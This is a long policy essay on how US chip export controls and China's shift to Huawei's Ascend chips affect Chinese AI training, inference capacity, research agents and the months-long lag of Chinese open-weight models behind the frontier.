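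The largest claim comes from Meituan, the Chinese food-delivery company. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Meituan developed LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made processors. Meituan's model card for *LongCat-2.0* gives about 48 billion active weights per token, more than 35 trillion training tokens and "millions of accelerator-hours" of pre-training. By the rule of six operations per active weight per token, pre-training would take about 10 trillion trillion operations, roughly as many as V4-Pro took. Ascend 910Cs at 30 percent utilisation would need about 12 million chip-hours for this, which is consistent with the model card.

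However, 50,000 chips would complete 12 million chip-hours in only ten days. Meituan probably ran the main training on part of the cluster for longer and used the rest for experiments or other jobs. So the run does not prove that 50,000 Chinese chips can train one model together, though it is still far more than DeepSeek reportedly managed in 2025. The model card calls the hardware "AI ASIC superpods", which suggests the chips are Huawei's, because Huawei sells linked groups of Ascend chips as SuperPODs.

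Others have made similar claims on a smaller scale. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, said it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model*. Chi and Xu report that ByteDance pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, and that China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, with 285 billion weights, on Ascend from start to finish. China Telecom also livestreamed the status of its training cluster for three days. That was unusually open, but a status screen shows only that the chips were busy.

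| Model | What reportedly ran on Chinese-designed chips | Scale | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | All training | About 6,000 Ascend 910Bs | Huawei |
| DeepSeek R2 (2025) | Failed training attempts; inference | Unknown | Financial Times sources |
| GLM-Image (2026) | All training | Ascend servers | Z.ai |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Inference; perhaps part of training | Unknown for training | DeepSeek and Huawei for inference; unnamed sources for training |
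| V4-Pro, retrained for operations research (2026) | Continued pre-training and fine-tuning | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Shenzhen institute and city government |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | All training and inference | 50,000-chip cluster | Meituan |
| Seed-OSS | Pre-training | Unknown | ByteDance |
| Xing4.1-Preview (2026) | All training and inference | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | China Telecom |

Almost every claim in the table comes from a company or public body with a stake in Chinese chips succeeding. The claims are still fairly credible as a group, because the numbers are plausible and several developers released models that anyone can test. But they are weaker evidence of independence from foreign suppliers than the word "domestic" implies. Many 910Cs contain processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so a company training on them is partly using up a stockpile of foreign parts.

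The next test is DeepSeek's V5. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese press report, based on industry sources, that the company will train it on Ascend. DeepSeek tried this with R2, failed and chose Nvidia, so success with V5 would be stronger evidence of a shift to domestic chips than another model from Huawei or a state-owned company.

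### CUDA, CANN and the cost of switching

A chip needs a small program, called a kernel, for each kind of calculation a model performs. Nvidia's CUDA platform supplies a large library of kernels, tools to write more, and software that coordinates many chips. Most AI researchers learned on CUDA and wrote their code for it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), is newer and has fewer ready-made parts. A developer that switches to Huawei's Ascend chips often has to write the missing kernels and find out which existing ones fail.

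In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), Yu, a researcher in Shenzhen, describes serving two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910s. Getting the models to work took twelve changes to the source code of the Ascend inference software. Splitting the model into two stages across the chips made the software merge data streams that should have stayed separate. This corrupted the output without causing a crash, so the fault was hard to notice. The chips also sometimes failed under sustained load and crashed the program, so Yu recommends software that detects crashes and restarts the service.

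Both systems eventually worked, and the version that could read images matched or beat the reference system on two standard tests. But Yu had to turn off several features that would have made the models faster. This is one researcher's experience on one machine, with a model whose unusual design is hard for new software to handle. Nvidia's inference program also ran V4 poorly until SemiAnalysis repaired part of it, and AMD's software worked poorly in the first days.

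The Shenzhen engineers found that communication between chips took 52 percent of the chips' working time when training on the untuned system. Kernels for V4's sparse attention, a method that uses only part of the earlier text, took about a quarter of the rest. These kernels spent their time moving data into place, which left most of the arithmetic hardware idle. The engineers raised utilisation from 11.7 to 34.2 percent by changing how they divided the model among the chips, shifting some work to ordinary processors and rewriting kernels.

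For this model, that is almost three times as much training from the same chips. The gain came from better software, which the controls do nothing to limit. It will be smaller for anyone who starts from a better-tuned system. The engineers also used an AI agent to help write the kernels, so the shortage of experienced Ascend programmers may matter less as AI gets better at coding.

Chinese developers also design models around weak links between chips. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's NVLink was more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with the 910C, which is why Huawei developed its own link, the Unified Bus. DeepSeek designed V4-Pro so that chips calculate while they exchange data. The company says that each gigabyte per second of link speed is then enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster links help little. At that ratio, an Ascend 950 needs only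 about 160 gigabytes per second for the traffic between the model's experts, far below the 600 gigabytes per second in the October 2022 rule. Other training traffic needs more, but a limit on link speed restricts a model like V4-Pro less than it restricted the models of 2022.

Software made for one Chinese chip does not automatically run on another. A project at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence now covers 35 chips from 21 makers, and Chi and Xu report that it can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer should also help smaller companies, because they can copy engineering that already works in production. The analyst Liu Dingding told Chu that they would no longer need to start from scratch. Each of these improvements makes it easier for companies still using Nvidia to switch.

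### Conflicting market shares

Estimates of Nvidia's and Huawei's shares of the Chinese market differ. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story, the research firm Bernstein estimated that each company had about 40 percent in 2025. It expected Nvidia to fall to around 8 percent in 2026 and Huawei to rise to about 50. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research put Nvidia at 55 percent in 2025. Kumar and Sahu give all Chinese chipmakers together 41 percent for that year, which fits Wang's figure and leaves about 4 percent for AMD and others.

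The figures most likely differ because some analysts measure market share by number of chips and others by sales value. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 805,000 chips in 2025, which would be 40 percent of the market only if the market was about 2 million chips. According to Chi and Xu, suppliers shipped 2 million in the first half of 2026 alone, so the 2025 market was probably larger and Huawei's share of chips smaller. But a 910C has about five times the TPP of an H20 and presumably costs more, so Huawei's share would be higher by value.

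Forecasts for 2026 also conflict. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that TrendForce expected Chinese companies to have half of the AI chip market. Bernstein expected Huawei alone to have half. TrendForce may have expected Nvidia to sell large numbers of H200s in China.

A rising share also doesn't mean that Huawei is supplying more computing power. In Bernstein's figures for 2025, Huawei has a 40 percent share. If Nvidia's sales fell until its share was only 8 percent and every other company's sales stayed the same, Huawei's share would rise to 61 percent, while total sales would shrink by about a third.

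These shares also cover only one year's sales, and they probably miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chips stay in use for years, so a large part of the work still runs on Nvidia chips that companies bought earlier. Market share is therefore a good measure of what Chinese companies can buy legally, but not of what they run their models on.

### Did the controls create the rival?

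Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, blames the controls for the company's loss of the Chinese market. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of that market before the controls took effect, and acknowledged that its Chinese competitors had become "giants". Jordamøn (2026), in the pseudonymous blog post *Two Can Play at That Game*, argues that Washington restricted, restored and revoked access so often that Chinese planners learned never to rely on American chips.

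Huang's timeline is roughly right, though he wants to sell chips in China. Kumar and Sahu report that Chinese chipmakers supplied less than 10 percent of China's AI chips in 2020 and 41 percent in 2025. CSIS finds the same pattern in chipmaking machines, where Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market before the controls, despite years of state support, and 35 percent by 2025.

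Others answer that Beijing had already chosen self-sufficiency and would not have abandoned it if America had kept sales open. Beijing began its largest campaign to build a chip industry in 2014 and 2015, well before Washington restricted Huawei, and has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on it. Huawei's AI chips also came before the controls, since TSMC was already making Ascend processors when Washington cut Huawei off in 2020. China also had a domestic programme for its supercomputers before the American refusal that people often credit with producing it.

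But the campaign did poorly until the controls arrived. Beijing wanted Chinese factories to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by 2025, but they reached about 30 percent. CSIS attributes much of the failure to customers, who preferred better foreign chips and resisted pressure to buy Chinese ones. The controls gave those customers a reason to buy Chinese chips, because a company that relied on Nvidia could now suddenly lose its supplier. Besides revenue, such customers give Chinese chipmakers fault reports and their engineers' time, as DeepSeek did for Huawei.

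This explanation is persuasive, but CSIS supports it mostly by comparing the years before and after the controls. Demand for AI chips also surged after 2022, Chinese chips improved, and in 2024 Beijing started a new $47.5 billion chip fund and reportedly told telecom companies to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Some of Beijing's measures were responses to the controls. A stronger test would compare Chinese firms that lost a foreign supplier with similar firms that did not, tracking their patents, investment and purchases from Chinese suppliers over time.

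Older kinds of chip offer a comparison, since the American controls aim at advanced ones. Chinese capacity for these older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the world total. State support evidently could build an industry without controls on its products. The comparison is only rough, because Chinese buyers also switched to domestic versions of these chips for fear that Washington would restrict them next.

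American makers of chipmaking machines told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were still growing, but much more slowly than they would have if Chinese customers had not been replacing American equipment. This evidence is also only suggestive, because those companies lobby on export policy and no one can observe the sales they would have made.

The controls on finished chips pushed customers towards Huawei, while the controls on manufacturing equipment and HBM kept it from supplying all of them. Without the limits on equipment and memory, Huawei could probably make more and better chips. If Washington had controlled only equipment and memory, Huawei would have faced the same production problems with fewer committed customers. This is the best argument for Huang's position, but that policy would also have let Chinese developers buy as many Nvidia chips as they wanted.

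The controls probably brought the switch to domestic chips forward by some years. Beijing would have kept promoting domestic chips without the controls, but Chinese AI companies would have had much less reason to cooperate. DeepSeek's experience with R2 fits this reading. It tried Huawei's Ascend chips because regulators urged it to, and returned to Nvidia when the attempt failed.

### The H200: Washington offers and Beijing refuses

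If the controls were the only reason Chinese companies were moving to Huawei, those companies should have bought many H200s once Washington reopened sales in January 2026. Kumar and Sahu report that ten Chinese companies had approval to buy up to 75,000 each, or 750,000 in total.

But that same month, Beijing told customs agents to block H200 imports, and officials told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary. In April, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any H200s because the Chinese government "has not let them buy the chips". According to Jordamøn, the two governments also set conflicting conditions, with Washington requiring the chips to stay in China and Beijing wanting companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad. In late November, Beijing was still withholding approval for some 600,000 of the chips.

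Beijing's refusal is strong evidence that relaxing the controls in 2026 would not bring back the market Nvidia had in 2022. Beijing accepted a loss of computing power to protect the market for domestic chips. It did not refuse because China had enough chips, since the withheld shipment was large even compared with Huawei's own output.

The refusal is weaker evidence about why Beijing wanted that protection. CSIS quotes one Chinese explanation, that after American sanctions "escaping this chokehold is more important in the long run". If that was the motive, the refusal was a result of the controls. But Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency since 2014 and might have limited Nvidia's sales anyway once Huawei had a usable product. It may also have been holding out for a better offer, since Washington wanted a quarter of the revenue, reserved the right to refuse any sale, and was offering an older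 chip while withholding the Blackwell generation.

The episode is also weak evidence of what Chinese companies themselves want. Some were paying several times the American price for smuggled Nvidia chips while their government blocked legal ones. Beijing has kept out finished chips that compete with Huawei's, but it hasn't rejected foreign technology in general, and Huawei still depends on imported memory.

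## What does a developer lose when it is short of inference compute?

A company without enough chips to run its models has to turn customers away or make them wait. It also takes longer to build its next model, because much of the work of improving a model now consists of running one. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of the money went to research and development, which includes a great deal of inference.

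### Attempts for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. A program scores a batch of attempts, for instance by running the code the model wrote. The developer then adjusts the model's weights and sends them back to the chips that generate the next batch.

Writing the attempts a model trains on is ordinary decode, and it can take about half of the chip time. Training on a token takes about six operations per active weight, and writing it takes two. But an H100 uses only about 16 percent of its arithmetic capacity when writing and perhaps 40 percent when training. Two operations at 16 percent take as long as 12.5 at full speed, and six at 40 percent take as long as 15, so writing would take about 45 percent of the time. The share rises if the developer discards some attempts without training on them.

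Inference for reinforcement learning is fairly easy to move to other hardware. The chips that generate the attempts need a fresh copy of the weights in each cycle, but a terabyte of weights takes only 80 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit connection. Speed for a single user also matters less, since nobody is waiting for the answer. Nesov guesses in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that developers could accept much slower inference for reinforcement learning than for their customers. Slow chips still delay training, because the next adjustment to the weights has to wait until enough attempts are finished, and a long programming task can take thousands of steps.

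Mixing makes of chip causes a subtler problem. Adjusting the weights correctly requires the probability the model assigned to each token when it generated that token. Chips that round numbers differently will compute slightly different probabilities, and these errors can distort the training. This may be one reason why DeepSeek wanted its low-level programs to match the Nvidia versions bit for bit.

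### Text for other models to learn from

Developers also use finished models to write or rewrite training text. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment listing recent training techniques, includes one in which a model rephrases factual and mathematical text. This worked better than repeatedly showing the new model the same text.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute. They count data generation as work on capabilities and put customer traffic that the company later trains on in a separate category. Compute used for that traffic both serves customers and improves the next model, so no rule about hardware could separate the two uses.

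Generating text takes fairly little compute, however. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, published in March 2025, reports that over a day's traffic a server with eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per chip. At that rate a trillion tokens would take about 150,000 chip-hours, whereas pre-training a model the size of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 on the same chips would take roughly 7 million. Synthetic data needs more compute than this suggests, because developers discard much of what they generate and larger models generate text more slowly, but a shortage of inference compute probably still affects it less than it affects reinforcement learning.

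### Thinking longer

A model can also use more compute on each question. It may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and have a checking program pick the best. This is still inference because the weights don't change, but it can make up for a smaller training run.

Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in 2021 with programs that played the board game Hex. A program trained with ten times as much compute played equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per move. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI looked at a wider set of methods in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) and estimated that a developer could often cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer.

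A developer with a tenth of its rivals' training compute could therefore still match them on a few thousand important questions by using more inference compute on each one. It could not do so for a hundred million users, because every question needs the extra compute. If the developer is also short of inference compute, it can't match its rivals even on the few thousand questions. Controls that restrict only training chips leave this workaround open, which is one reason the H20 mattered.

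In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argues that the policy consequences of extra inference depend on when it takes place. If it takes place when people use the model, the first very capable systems will be expensive to run, so few copies will run at first. Publishing the weights will then matter less, since whoever downloads them also needs a lot of compute. Legal limits based on training compute will miss models that owe their ability to long reasoning.

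A developer that runs the extra inference internally can keep the benefit. A model thinks for a long time about a problem, and the developer then trains it to reach the same answer with less thought. The improved model thinks for a long time about harder problems, and the process repeats. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, by searching many moves ahead and then training its network to choose the moves the search had found. Because inference compute improves the weights in this process, the distinction between training and inference no longer helps identify which chips make a model more capable. Ord thought the effects of this internal use were harder to predict and might include AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

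### Agents that do research

AI agents now write code, start experiments and monitor training runs at the leading laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The agents' total working time was below the human staff's until June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

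In November OpenAI put the median user at $2,400 a day, four times the August figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. The agents finished 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed three-quarters of the time at the difficult code that serves models.

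These amounts give a rough idea of how many chips a research team needs for its agents. DeepSeek's 2025 accounts valued an H800 at $2 an hour, so $2,400 would rent 50 of them for a day. But customer prices include a profit, and DeepSeek calculated that its own full prices would bring in about 6.5 times its hardware costs. If OpenAI's margin were similar, the median researcher would be using about eight chips. A lab with 500 such researchers would therefore need between 4,000 and 25,000 chips for agents alone. Alibaba could find that many, but they might be most of the chips a start-up rents.

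Agents speed up research only if there are also chips to test their ideas on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

Research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Research labour can come from people or from AI. A laboratory that lost half its experiment compute but kept its researchers would progress 27 percent more slowly, since 0.5^0.45 is about 0.73. If agents did almost all the work, and the laboratory lost half the chips that run them as well as half its experiment compute, its progress would halve. A shortage of inference compute therefore slows research more when people do less of the work. The exponents are a guess, but Tadepalli says that the conclusions about Anthropic do not depend on this equation. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, had attributed 80 percent of the company's recent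 acceleration to AI. That share falls below half once Tadepalli counts the growth in research compute that Anthropic would choose to go with the AI labour.

Some evidence suggests that research can continue with very few chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute needed to develop 36 pre-training techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s or fewer, and Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow innovation much. But the compute required for the more demanding techniques doubled every year, and published papers rarely mention all the failed experiments. A laboratory with few chips could probably keep finding new methods, but would find it harder to learn which ones still work in a very large model.

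### The final run is a small part of the bill

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is evidence against the common picture of a laboratory's compute as one enormous training run.

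Performing 10^26 operations on H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or 1.6 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in six months. Ten runs of that size would come to 16 percent.

Experiments take up much of the remainder. A laboratory wants to be sure of its methods before it commits to a long and costly run, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Anthropic estimated that during one week in July, about 12 percent of its research compute went to research that AI itself drove and 6 percent to safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures cover only one week at one company, so they are weak evidence for any general claim. Anthropic also warns in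 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the shares would change if companies agreed to slow down.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, passes on a clarification that the count in Kaplan's statement includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a large second stage of training. But Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov replies in the same thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have needed more than 10^26 operations, and guesses that the flagship Anthropic has postponed until January would need about 15 times as many.

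Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the same figures that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, so the company now recommends 10^25, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He also expects progress to speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the search for better methods.

Despite chip controls, the best-equipped Chinese companies could probably complete a training run the size of most 2026 Claude models, if they can keep 50,000 chips working together. At the 30 percent utilisation Huawei achieved in 2025, 50,000 Ascend 910Cs, as many as Meituan's cluster had, would need about 14 weeks for 10^26 operations. Using as many operations would not be enough to produce a Claude-class model, because Anthropic's methods account for much of the result. To find those methods, a laboratory has to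 run experiments, reinforcement learning and agents all year, and the number of chips matters most for this work. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### How many agents could Huawei's chips run?

A short formula gives the number of agents that a stock of chips can run at once:

Agents = chips × share in use × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

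Huawei's 2026 output is about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Some chips will be idle, uninstalled or used for training, so suppose that half of all the chips run agents at any moment.

DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that its servers generated 168 billion tokens in a day on an average of 1,814 H800s, or about 1,070 tokens per second per chip. This is lower than the 1,850 above because it also counts the chips that were processing prompts, which makes it the better figure here. Huawei's chips perform below their ratings, and the 910C's results suggest subtracting a quarter, which leaves about 800 tokens per second.

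If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, several times faster than a person reads, the central estimate is 880,000 × 0.5 × 800 ÷ 50, or about 7 million agents. The table gives the estimate under less and more favourable assumptions.

| | Cautious | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 500,000 | 880,000 | 1.3 million |
| Share in use | 25 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
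| Tokens per second per chip | 300 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Tokens per second per agent | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Agents at once | about 400,000 | about 7 million | about 83 million |

The outer columns, which are calculated as if all four errors went in the same direction, differ by a factor of more than 200. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the answer is probably right to within a factor of about four, or 2 to 28 million.

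The true number is more likely in the lower half of that range. DeepSeek's 2025 traffic came mostly from chat, with an average context of about 5,000 tokens. Agents use far more context, and prompts to DeepSeek's current production system average 98,000 tokens. V4-Pro also has more than twice as many weights as the model DeepSeek served in 2025. Better software and sparse attention offset some of these increases. The earlier estimate for the 950DTs alone was about 2 million.

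The comparison with Nvidia is more reliable because the most uncertain assumptions apply to both companies. Nvidia's 2026 output could run at least 26 times as many agents as Huawei's, whatever speed is assumed for an agent. Still, on the central assumptions, a single Chinese laboratory, DeepSeek, could run about 640,000 agents on the 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips it plans to install in Inner Mongolia. Whether these agents would be useful researchers depends on the model and on how many chips are left for the experiments they propose.

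### What the move to Chinese chips frees

Moving inference to domestic chips can free many of a company's Nvidia chips for training. If inference took up a share s of the company's foreign compute, the amount left for training and experiments grows by s ÷ (1 − s). At Anthropic's upper limit of a third, that is a gain of 50 percent. A company with a very popular app might use 60 percent for inference and would gain 150 percent. If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, the first gain equals about three and a half months of progress and the second about eight.

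Laboratories move chips between uses quickly. DeepSeek said in its 2025 disclosure that it used fewer servers for customers at night and gave the rest to research and training. OpenAI described a similar shift in August 2026, after security rules had restricted experiments on its strongest class of models, Astra. In one week the chips assigned to those models fell by 59 percent, but growth in work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

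When a Chinese company moves inference to domestic chips, how much training compute it gains depends on which chips it frees. Judged by memory bandwidth, the 320,000 950DTs expected in 2026 could take over text generation from about 380,000 H800s, which are better at training. Replacing H20s would free much less training compute per 950DT. Replacing a million H20s would take a million 950DTs, three times the expected 2026 output, and the company would gain only 150,000 H100-equivalents for training.

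The company also gives up some flexibility. DeepSeek could train on its H800s at night because they were good at both inference and training. Huawei's 950PR has too little memory bandwidth to be a good substitute for some kinds of training.

Inference stays scarce because customers, reinforcement learning, long reasoning and research agents all need to generate many tokens quickly, and in China they would all compete for the same few hundred thousand chips with fast memory. In May 2026, Emberson and Sevilla found that the world's demand for tokens seemed to be rising much faster than the capacity to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. American companies face the same pressure, though they have far more money and chips. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has grown about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s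 compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You.

A Chinese developer short of inference compute would probably serve its customers first, because they pay for its other work, and cut back on agents and experiments. Its next model would then arrive later, even if it had enough Nvidia chips for the final training run. It could also charge more, limit the length of its models' reasoning, or publish the weights and let other companies find the chips to run them.

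## Which AI risks does a compute shortage reduce?

A developer short of chips trains its next model later and runs fewer copies of it. How much this improves safety depends on the harm. A criminal needs one copy of a capable model to break into a bank, while a government needs a great many to automate weapons research. When one copy is enough to cause harm, a chip shortage could help only by delaying the model, so the length of the delay matters.

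### How late are Chinese models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched the score of a version of Anthropic's Claude that was 64 days old. No better open-weight model appeared in the next month, so by 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days.

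The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer gaps in its own tests. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July, it judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months.

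Other estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for leading open-weight models during most of 2025. Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best closed models had reached GLM-5.3's level 6 to 7 months earlier.

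A model can also be close to the frontier overall and far behind in one dangerous skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when it came out in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it scored 32.2 percent on a test of writing exploits, programs that use a security flaw, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The model did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20.

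Three months is probably too short an estimate for most purposes. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can practise for public tests on similar tasks, but not for private ones. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Six to eight months seems a better guess for abilities that nobody has specially trained for, but that is still well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

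The chip controls' share of the gap is harder to estimate. Mahmood (2026), testifying to a House committee in April, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023. The controls tightened several times in those years, and recent measurements are still close to that average. The gap might have closed without the controls, or they might have added little to it. They have delayed Chinese developers by at most the whole gap, unless those developers would otherwise have taken the lead.

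### Why the gap is months and not years

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which makes the gap about sevenfold. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad narrow it a little. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but that figure exaggerates the disadvantage of Chinese developers because they also use Nvidia chips.

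Because algorithms improve, a ratio like that produces a fairly short lag. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and a Chinese developer's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Bogaart and colleagues find new capacity growing worldwide. The developer's effective compute then grows tenfold a year. With a seventh of the leader's compute, it would match the leader's current model in about 10 months, and with a twenty-sixth, in about 17. The calculation is crude, but it shows that a sevenfold gap in chips is unlikely to produce a lag of several years.

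The measured lag is somewhat shorter than 10 months. One reason may be that companies now make much of their progress after pre-training. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. The two models came out two months apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro was likewise Kimi K3 with more reinforcement learning. Chinese-made chips can do much of this post-training work, so moving inference to them weakens both the delay and the limit on scale.

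Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in real ability. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert is surprised that the compute gap has not widened the capability gap. He thinks open developers are very good at keeping pace on established benchmarks, but that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with the same score. If he is right, part of the lag expected from the compute gap exists but doesn't show up on the usual tests.

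### Learning from American models

Distillation is a third explanation, and the most contentious. A developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives its model some of the benefit of the compute that went into the stronger one, because a model that imitates a good solution to a programming problem doesn't have to find it through thousands of failed attempts. The developer needs access to the other company's service, but comparatively few chips.

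The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models in November. They write that federal investigations caught major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. They also found that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on abilities extracted this way.

There is good evidence of the harvesting, but "much" is hard to check. The committees want tighter restrictions, and the American developers they consulted compete with the companies accused. The pattern of releases doesn't settle the question either, because a developer will be some months behind whether it learns from published models or has fewer chips. A better test is now under way, because American companies and agencies are trying to stop the practice. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions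 are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap might grow to as much as nine months under the combined pressure of export controls and this crackdown. If it does, it will be hard to tell which was responsible.

Either way, a chip control can't stop distillation. Holding back a Chinese developer also requires American companies to know who their customers are.

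### Copies that run on American chips

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a chip shortage in China doesn't limit how many copies users elsewhere can run. The House committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that American companies are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. No export rule stops these companies from getting the hardware to run them.

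Governments also lose track of the copies. The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. Inspectors could find a radio on a mast, but a model is harder to trace because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

The shortage may even encourage Chinese companies to publish their model weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. The company planned to release the weights a week later, which would let other organisations host the model on their own chips. Moonshot did not explain why it was releasing them, and it had published weights before,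 but a company that can't meet demand loses less by letting others host its model.

Beijing has its own reasons to encourage publication, since the State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". That could change, as some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

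Some open-weight models are American. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the best closed models. If every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, an American one would therefore offer the same abilities about three months later. So a perfect chip embargo on China could currently delay any danger from open-weight models by roughly three months at most.

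### One model in the wrong hands

Criminals and terrorists need a model above some level of skill and without working safeguards, but they don't need many copies of it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet sent to users. The model then built working attacks on six versions of Firefox that required the victim only to load a web page. Each attack took about $1,000 of compute, which at $2 an hour per chip is eight chips for less than three days.

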